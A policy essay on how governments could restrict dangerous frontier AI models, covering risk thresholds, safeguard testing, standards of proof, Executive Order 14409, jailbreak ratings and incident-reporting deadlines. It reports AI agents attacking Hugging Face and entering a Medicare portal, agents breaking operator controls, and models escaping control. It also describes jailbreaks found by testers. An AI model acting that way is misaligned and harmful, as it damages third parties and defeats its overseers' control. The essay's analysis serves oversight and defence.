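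California's definition, in SB 53, covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a criminal directs at each stage therefore falls outside the definition. This gap matters less in California, which uses the definition to decide what developers must assess and report. But lawmakers should leave the oversight condition out of an emergency trigger, since a supervised attack can do just as much damage.

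Words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave most of the decision to whoever applies them. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed its thresholds. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, but some company thresholds would be hard to measure. Google DeepMind's threshold, as METR quotes it, depends on how much extra harm a model can be expected to cause, so applying it requires a guess about attackers as well as a test of the model. One of Meta's scenarios, that small groups with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex biological procedures, is closer to something a laboratory could check.

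Uplift also depends on what a model's help is compared with. For its High threshold, OpenAI compares help with known biological and chemical threats to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for CB-2. SB 53 excludes information that is available in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A fixed baseline makes gradual increases in danger easier to notice. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by a fifth over the last one, no single release would look alarming, but after four releases the chance would have roughly doubled. But a model can exceed a fixed baseline even when freely available models give the same help, and restricting it would then achieve little. Officials should therefore have to show separately that an order would reduce the danger.

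If a law refers to a company's threshold, the company can change the law by rewording the threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In version 3.3 it reworded CB-2 and called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The company's 2025 policy had a higher weapons threshold that covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, including help that greatly sped up their existing work. Mythos 5.2 greatly speeds up experts' reading and computation, so someone could have argued that it met the older wording. It is much harder to argue that it meets CB-2, which now requires that a model can replace a world-leading specialist.

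The new text is more precise and may well be better. Still, a company that benefits from a threshold shouldn't be able to change it, so legislators should copy the wording they want into the statute. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. Its September description of the Critical level already differed from the framework. The description referred to "many well-protected systems" but omitted the requirements that these be critical systems and that the model find flaws of every severity.

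### Testing with safeguards on and off

Testing a model without safeguards measures what it could do for someone who steals its weights, downloads them after they are published, or finds an unknown jailbreak. Testing it with safeguards on measures what customers can get from the service today. The same model can look dangerous in the first test and safe in the second.

Without safeguards, Astra is a much stronger hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, as tests on UK AISI's hardest cyber range showed. But The National CIO Review reports that in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests and Sol only 59%. Officials would therefore restrict Astra first if they looked only at capability, but Sol first if they looked only at refusals. Neither measure settles which service is more dangerous, because one answer from Astra might do more damage than many from Sol.

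OpenAI rated Astra on its capability but released it because of its safeguards. Anthropic's proposals would let an agency restrict a model on grounds of risk only if the model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. That test is reasonable for an online service, but it works poorly when a company has good filters and poor security around its weights, or when it is about to publish the weights.

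A government should ask for test results both with and without safeguards, and use those that fit the decision. For decisions about publishing weights, protecting them from theft or giving staff unfiltered access, it should look at the model without safeguards. For an order against an online service, it should also look at the version customers use, including any looser version for vetted organisations. Officials who saw only tests with safeguards might not learn of a dangerous capability until the safeguards failed. But if the law relied only on tests without them, Astra would be in a permanent state of emergency and the power would become a licensing rule.

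The request must also define "off". A provider can switch off a filter in moments because it is a separate program, but the training that makes a model refuse is part of its weights and can't be switched off the same way. Testers also need a version without that training, or they may mistake a refusal for an inability to help.

### How sure officials must be

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it applied a very low standard of proof. After only a few days of tests, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions, and planned tests with government agencies. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber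 capabilities* (2026). OpenAI needed another 25 days to conclude that Astra was Critical.

"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable standard for a company deciding about its own model, but it gives a government too much discretion. No test can prove that a strong model lacks a capability, so officials could apply the phrase to nearly any strong model. When OpenAI used it, the company also had results that pointed to danger. A law that adopts the phrase should require officials to name such results, state what remains uncertain, and set a date for the tests that could resolve it.

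Credible evidence is a higher standard. The phrase has no single legal meaning, so the statute should define it, perhaps as evidence that is specific, comes from a reliable source, can be checked by others, and indicates a real danger, even if some evidence points the other way. Two independent teams reproducing the same jailbreak would meet this standard, but an anonymous claim on social media would not.

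"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, the usual standard in American and British civil courts. This standard makes sense when restricting a harmless model is as bad as leaving a dangerous one alone, which is rarely the case here. If leaving a dangerous model alone does nine times as much harm, officials should act once the probability of danger passes 10%, the point at which the expected harm from each choice is equal.

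A restriction does more harm the longer it lasts, so longer restrictions should require stronger evidence. A finding of "cannot rule out", backed by positive results, could justify compulsory testing, tighter security and a hold of a few days on publishing weights. Credible evidence could support a restriction of about a month, which officials could renew only if they found the danger more likely than not. Judging by OpenAI's 25 days, a month can be long enough to improve the evidence on cyber capabilities. Biology will often take longer. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published six months later.

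The law must also state what officials have to prove, such as that a model has a dangerous capability or that danger remains after safeguards are applied. By the time OpenAI released Astra, it had become more confident in the model's capability, but its estimate of the remaining danger had presumably fallen because of the new safeguards.

### Applying the standards to a laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much depends on the exact claim. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure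 was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Some other results favoured the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant. Participants with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Assembling DNA went worse, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

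After the trial, the researchers saw how few people had finished and decided to pool the tasks in one analysis. They estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. This analysis deserves less trust than one planned before the trial. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies roughly a 13% chance that the models at least doubled the chance of success.

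| Claim about mid-2025 models | Cannot rule out | Credible evidence | More likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| They help novices somewhat with a typical task | Met | Met | Met, but only by the later analysis |
| They at least double a novice's success on a typical task | Met | Doubtful | Not met |
| They enable a novice to make a dangerous virus from start to finish | Met, because the trial did not test this | Not met | Not met |

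The companies' definitions leave open whether this counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help. For the three core tasks together, the later analysis gave a multiplier of 1.32. Since 6.6% of people succeeded without models, that would mean about two more successes per hundred people. Lawmakers might reasonably ignore such an increase if the risk were a minor crime, but worry about it if the risk were a pandemic.

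The trial's results cannot establish whether a model from late 2026 is dangerous. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last part of the study. The upper limit of 2.62 applies only to those models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, because later models are better, people are learning to use them, and specialised tools can extend their capabilities. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

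Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 is newer, but it tested experts' plans and relied on estimates of what they could have done unaided. It provides little evidence about whether a novice could now complete the steps that most people failed in 2025. To find out, a government will have to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and many more participants, and start before an emergency.

### A sample trigger

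Lawmakers could combine these elements as follows:

> The Secretary may restrict a named model for up to 30 days after finding credible evidence that (a) without safeguards, the model would give a person or group a substantially better chance than they would have without AI of carrying out an attack capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage; and (b) the model's current safeguards and security do not reliably prevent such use.

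The figures come from SB 53. A jailbreak, a theft or a near miss could be evidence for part (b), and a plan to publish the weights would satisfy it automatically. "Substantially" still needs a definition, which for a biological weapon might be doubling the chance of success on the hardest steps. Based on Hong and colleagues' evidence, mid-2025 models would probably not have met that test.

Anthropic offers lawmakers a narrower option, in which the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. The agency would need a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator, or a defect in their reports or the evaluation. This protects companies from arbitrary orders, but the agency could not act on intelligence about an imminent attack alone if the developer and its evaluator had both missed the danger. An emergency power should let officials use their own evidence and then require them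 to defend it quickly in court. Anthropic's paper suggests that for imminent catastrophes, a restriction could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

### Public and secret thresholds

One objection to a public threshold is that it is arbitrary. An attack that could kill 51 people is hardly different from one that could kill 49, and a developer who knows the line can stop just short of it. The usual reply is that any legal limit, such as a speed limit, has this problem, and that companies need to know the rules before they spend billions on a model. This reply is persuasive when the threshold measures the danger itself, but less so when it measures something only loosely related to the danger.

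OpenAI's latest proposal would base shared limits for superintelligent systems on perplexity and other tests, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare across laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

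Secret thresholds, such as the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, are harder to train against and reveal less about the attacks a government fears. But a company that cannot see the test cannot show that it is faulty, and the public cannot tell whether officials apply it equally to companies they favour and companies that criticise the government.

Little besides the test questions needs to be secret. A government can publish the harm it wants to prevent, the baseline and the standard of proof, and show each developer its own results. If a developer challenges an order, a judge can examine the questions in private. But few judges could tell a good virology test from a bad one, so the law should provide an independent expert with a security clearance to argue against the government's interpretation of the test.

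## Getting the evidence in time

An official can restrict a model only after learning that it is dangerous, and the people who learn this first usually work for its developer. Evidence can reach the government through tests before release, reports of incidents or jailbreaks, employees who speak out, and intelligence agencies. In the United States, most of these routes depend on the developer's cooperation.

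### Testing before release

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, and other leading developers later agreed to do the same. The developer gives CAISI's staff private access to a model, and the staff run their own tasks and attacks on it. CAISI cannot force a company to take part or to wait for the results.

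CAISI is also small and in some disarray. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. The center stopped publishing reports on how safely models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

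Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more money and attention, while critics fear that the White House will soften its findings to please the industry. Both could happen. Quick access to the president would help in an emergency, but if the White House can change a finding before anyone else sees it, a court may never learn what the testers found. The law could prevent this by requiring the testers to send signed findings to the responsible secretary and Congress at the same time.

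UK AISI has more money but no power over American companies. In April 2026 it took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on many requests, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). According to Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5, UK AISI also jailbroke that model within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. American officials could therefore have read about one jailbreak of Fable 5 before they restricted the model over another, which outside companies had reported.

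### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that created a more formal route to national security officials. Two months earlier, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an unsigned draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and an early version would reportedly have made this compulsory.

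Much of the order concerns defending computer networks. For example, it directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches. Section 3, which deals with the models themselves, gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark is a secret set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that passes a certain threshold is designated a covered frontier model by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must first consult other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

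A developer can ask whether the framework covers a model that is still in development. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before release to the partners, although several summaries describe it as a wait before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Government access could start on 30 January, 61 days before the public gets the model. But because the period is "up to" 30 days, access could also start only two days before the partners get the model.

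A month is probably enough to run an existing cyber test, since UK AISI needed only four days with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It is not enough to create a test as hard as Zero Energy, which took the institute five months to design.

The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but this disclaimer covers only Section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Fable 5 under export-control law ten days later without contradicting the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

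Once a model is on sale, the NSA can benchmark and designate it without the developer's consent, but designation creates no duty under the order. Before release, the agency needs the developer to provide access. Breaking Defense's (2026) report that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight is therefore true only in a limited sense.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent. NIST does help develop the benchmark. The final order names NIST's director, whom the initial draft had left out, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

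*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the stronger criticism that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies make the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. But they depend on government contracts, often from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

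### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. It did not release the document, the measures used in testing or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Semafor's *View* reports that officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details. In September a coalition from the left and right called for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know.

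He asks whether developers may still share their models with foreign governments. If the framework forbids or delays this, UK AISI could lose early access to American models, and the US government could lose the results of a tester with eight times CAISI's budget. He also asks which models the framework covers. People familiar with the matter told Politico that it applies only to top American products. If so, a cheaper model specialised for hacking might escape review.

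Semafor's columnist partly defends the secrecy. He thinks the government does not yet have much of a method to hide, and that early access mainly gives it a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which a government would want to keep private anyway. His argument doesn't explain why a developer cannot read how long a review lasts or who will have access to its weights.

### The dispute over licensing

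Whether the framework amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that refuses to take part, and on paper nothing happens. Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

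Critics on both the right and the left think otherwise. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on 26 June that the order had in effect established involuntary licensing, citing the action against Fable 5 and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the same case in more detail. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone but began with a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, twelve days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

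GPT-5.6 is better evidence for the critics than Fable 5. OpenAI waited for officials to agree before it released GPT-5.6 broadly, as it would under an approval rule, whereas the government restricted Fable 5 only after its release, as it would under an emergency power. But this is one case, and nobody knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. Lawyers took the possibility of pressure seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their schedules, and Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* warned that participation might be close to mandatory in practice. The largest developers probably face an informal approval system, without the published standard or right of appeal that a formal licence would give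 them.

An emergency power can make evidence harder to get, because a company that expects a delay after showing officials a dangerous result has a reason to show it late or not look for it. American aviation has a similar problem, so NASA collects pilots' confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots when NASA can't. AI testers would have to tell the officials who issue orders about a serious danger, but the law could promise that a developer who reports promptly won't be fined for what it reports.

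### Who tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers

The benchmark under the order measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking.

Other arrangements partly fill this gap. In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing by subject. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its current role in 2025, it kept biosecurity and chemical weapons among the center's subjects.

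| Danger | Main testers in the US government | UK AISI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The NSA, with classified tests, and CAISI, with unclassified ones | Tests models, including in simulated networks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Tests models and their safeguards |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, because the necessary knowledge is classified | Not a main subject of its published tests |

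Developers take part in all of this testing voluntarily. The nuclear agency, for example, has worked with Anthropic on tests and on a filter that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Outside cyber, there is no equivalent of the NSA director's designation, so no official has to decide after the tests whether a model is dangerous.

A government could extend the designation to biology and chemistry and let CAISI make it, leaving nuclear capabilities to the nuclear agency. The 30 days would be far too short for new laboratory work like the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues. Officials would have to run such trials continuously on the models already available, and use the 30 days to check how much better the new model is at the steps where people in those trials had failed.

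### Receiving and rating jailbreak reports

A customer, a competitor or a criminal may find a model's next jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the order against Fable 5 for following a jailbreak report rather than a formal test. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) responded to the same episode by proposing a standing process run by CAISI and the NSA.

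Under this proposal, staff would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants. They would also try it on other companies' models, which would make it harder to single out one company for a weakness they all share. They would then rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what they could safely tell the public. CAISI and the NSA would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

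CNAS would rate each jailbreak on four scales. Suppose a security company reports a jailbreak for a model with strong cyber capabilities. CNAS describes levels but assigns no numbers, so the scores from 1 to 3 are only an illustration.

| Scale | From lowest to highest | The invented report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | Works on one request, on many in one field, or on many across several fields | Works on many cyber requests but none about biology | 2 |
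| Depth | Works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or in long tasks the model carries out as an agent | Works in long agentic tasks | 3 |
| Unlocks | Gives help that is minor or already available, up to help with severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach | Gives working exploits for an unpatched flaw in equipment that controls water plants | 3 |
| Diffusion | Known to one expert team, to groups that share methods, or to anyone because it is public | Known to three researchers | 1 |

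CNAS recommends matching the response to the rating, with options ranging from a simple fix to identity checks for users to cutting off public access. Here the developer should start fixing the problem immediately and limit the affected cyber functions to verified customers until it is fixed. The government should warn the water plants and the manufacturer. Shutting down the whole service would be excessive while only three people know the jailbreak. If one of them posted it online that night, diffusion would rise to 3, and officials could reasonably suspend public access until the fix worked.

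CNAS does not explain how to combine the four ratings, and adding them could rank a less dangerous jailbreak above a more dangerous one. The invented report scores 9, but a published jailbreak that works everywhere and only makes a model tell offensive jokes would score 10 (3 + 3 + 1 + 3). Multiplying the ratings widens the gap, to 18 against 27. Officials should therefore look first at what a jailbreak unlocks. If it unlocks nothing dangerous, they should ignore it for emergency purposes. Otherwise, they should use the other three ratings to decide how fast and how broadly to act.

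The proposal also lacks time limits. UK AISI needed only hours to find jailbreaks of its own, so a skilled team should often be able to reproduce an already described one within a day. A two-day limit for a first rating would be demanding but realistic, provided CAISI could afford weekend staff.

### Reporting deadlines

NIST distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety information from incident reporting, which NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines as a formal notification to a designated authority. Lawmakers have set or proposed quite different deadlines for such notifications:

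| Deadline | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | California's SB 53, for most safety incidents | In force |
| 72 hours | New York's RAISE Act; also California's SB 1047 | RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027; SB 1047 was vetoed |
| 48 hours | The EU's code of practice, when a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Applies to companies that sign the code |
| 24 hours | SB 53, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |

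These deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. Two incidents from 2026 show how much this starting point matters.

The Hugging Face incident lasted from 11 to 21 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. In the other incident, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later.

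| Deadline | Hugging Face: report due, counting from 20 July | Medicare: report due if the developer noticed on 18 June | Medicare: earliest discovery date that would make 10 September on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 4 August | 3 July | 26 August |
| 72 hours | 23 July | 21 June | 7 September |
| 48 hours | 22 July | 20 June | 8 September |
| 24 hours | 21 July | 19 June | 9 September |

No deadline of this kind would have made OpenAI report its role before 20 July, because the company did not yet know about it. After that date, a 15-day rule would have let OpenAI wait until 4 August to report agents that had broken into another business. The 48-hour response that Wasil and colleagues proposed for an escaped model is impossible if officials hear about the escape two weeks later.

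If Hugging Face, the victim, had been required to alert a national agency by 16 July, officials could have asked every large developer to search its logs for the attack. If the search had taken OpenAI a day, it would have found the attack in its logs on 17 July, three days earlier than it did.

For Medicare, how much a deadline would have helped depends on when the developer noticed the access. If it noticed at once, the 15-day rule would have brought the report forward by 69 days, and the 24-hour rule by only 14 more. If it discovered the access on 9 September while searching old logs, it would have met every deadline anyway, so none would have brought the report forward. Strict deadlines can also discourage companies from looking. A law should therefore require developers to monitor their agents and search their logs regularly, and should count the deadline from when a competent developer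 would have noticed.

SB 53's narrow definition of an incident might not have covered either case anyway, and its ordinary reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to notify the Australian government. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers more, including near misses and significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break its operator's controls. Developers should first notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and make any legally required reports. They should then share details with CAISI and the NSA, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

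The guidance is voluntary, and it excludes attacks directed by a hostile person, including through hidden instructions to the agent. A criminal using a model to hack a hospital would therefore not count as a "control incident". An emergency law needs to cover such attacks as well as control incidents. The guidance is more useful on evidence, where it recommends that developers keep the model's weights, its logs and even the actions their controls rejected, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

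The best rule would probably require a one-page notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, followed by a full report within 15 days. Some early notices will be wrong, and an agency with a $10 million annual budget could receive more of them than it can review. A severity scale would let its staff set most of them aside, but the October guidance leaves severity scores for future work. In November, NIST was still planning to examine what AI incident reports need to contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

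### Insiders, auditors and intelligence

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports, such as a failed test or a decision to test a weaker version of a model. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not protect contractors or most other staff. A contractor who noticed that Anthropic's biological filters were off would have had to rely on general employment law for protection.

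Insiders can also go public. AP reports that President Trump made several policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI. But a public warning rarely contains the test results that an official needs to justify an order. A better system would let the employee tell the agency which records to look for, and let the agency demand them from the company the same day, before anyone could alter them.

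Outside auditors may soon see some of these records routinely. Companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor helps an emergency official only if the auditor must report serious dangers to the government. Companies can also limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them, as AP notes.

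Intelligence agencies can learn things that no developer can, such as that a foreign service has stolen a model's weights. Officials may be unable to show this evidence to the developer without exposing a source, so the developer cannot correct errors in it or fix the problem. Companies should therefore have a few employees with security clearances who can see such evidence. The NSA has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. It may prefer to keep quiet about a model that finds flaws it would like to exploit. The NSA's test results should therefore also go to a civilian official responsible for network defence, such as the director of CISA.

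Evidence from every source should go to a single office that is staffed day and night and can wake the official who decides, because reports that look minor separately can be alarming together. CAISI might rate a jailbreak that elicits information about a virus as moderate because few people know about it, a developer might block a customer for asking about the same virus, and an intelligence agency might learn that this customer has ordered laboratory equipment. If the three reports go to three agencies, each agency may reasonably decide to wait.

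## Acting under existing law and the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

An official who has evidence that a model is dangerous also needs a law that allows a response. As of December 2026, no US statute gave officials a general power to restrict an AI model because it could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. They had to adapt laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and each of the main candidates leaves large gaps:

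| Law | What officials can do | Whom it reaches | How fast it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Require a licence before goods, software or technology go abroad or to a foreign national | Anyone who supplies the item to foreigners, including US companies with foreign staff | The same day, by letter | Americans who use a model at home; published weights; perhaps online access |
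| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Foreigners, and people under US jurisdiction who deal with them | The same day, once the president declares an emergency | Threats that arise mainly at home; "informational materials" |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Put defence orders first, allocate resources, demand information | Companies in the United States | Days or weeks | Gives no clear power to take a product off the market |
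| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Ask a court to stop someone from revealing nuclear weapons information | Anyone who has the information, even someone who worked it out alone | A day or two, if a judge agrees | Every danger except nuclear; free speech |
| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Order an inventor to keep a patent application secret | People who apply for patents | After agencies review the application | Weights and online services, which need no patent |

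### Licences, production orders and secrecy

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export rules. It normally controls an item by adding it to a public list, which can take months. BIS can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement can take effect immediately. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Wilful violations of the rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

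Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States has exported it to that person's home country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. The rule treats permanent residents like citizens. The export rules therefore cover release to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, but not to an American extremist who wants to make a nerve agent in Ohio. They also exempt most technology and software that anyone can freely obtain, so they largely do not cover published weights.

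Export rules let BIS send "is informed" letters about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons risks anywhere in the world, but they have no similar provision for cyberattacks in general. This may explain why Commerce relied on a provision about military intelligence when it acted against Fable 5.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block many kinds of dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It is most useful against foreign models. A 2019 order under the act, Executive Order 13873, lets Commerce prohibit dealings in communications technology from foreign adversaries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the act would be a weak legal basis for restricting an American model. The 2019 order targets imports, and the Berman Amendment forbids the president to use the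 act against "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that amendment when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, and a chatbot's answers seem at least as much like information as TikTok's videos do.

The Defense Production Act is better for getting evidence than for stopping a model. President Biden invoked it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An official could still use the act to demand test results or to give government work priority on a developer's computing power, provided that Congress has renewed the act's main powers, which otherwise expire. But before controlling how civilians get a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and a model that anyone can use online is hardly scarce.

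Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the patent office can keep an application secret for a year at a time if a defence agency considers publication harmful. This could delay publication of a new AI method for designing toxins, for example. It would not stop a company from keeping its methods to itself and selling access to the model.

### The Progressive case

The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Read literally, the act would cover a weapon design that a model worked out from public physics. Courts have not considered whether it applies to AI in this way, though they once considered its use against a magazine.

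In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government learned of the article and sued. On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily stopped publication, and on 26 March he extended the ban with a preliminary injunction.

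The government had to overcome the First Amendment presumption that any order stopping publication in advance is unconstitutional. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. Warren thought the bomb article was different because it concerned a current danger rather than history, a statute specifically covered such information, and a wrong decision could cause irreversible harm. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself manual, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner.

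The injunction lasted about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Chuck Hansen, that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right, so the case is a weak precedent for either side. By suing, the government also signalled that Morland was broadly correct. Attackers can similarly infer from an order against a model that somebody has found a jailbreak worth looking for.

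A government that restricts an online service has a better constitutional argument than it had in the 1979 *Progressive* case, because it is regulating what a tool does for its customers instead of suppressing an article. An order against publishing weights would be closer to *Progressive*. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, although the government may regulate what the code does. Weights are less obviously protected, since nobody can read them. A developer's lawyers would still raise the argument, and a judge might suspend the order while considering it.

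### The afternoon of 12 June

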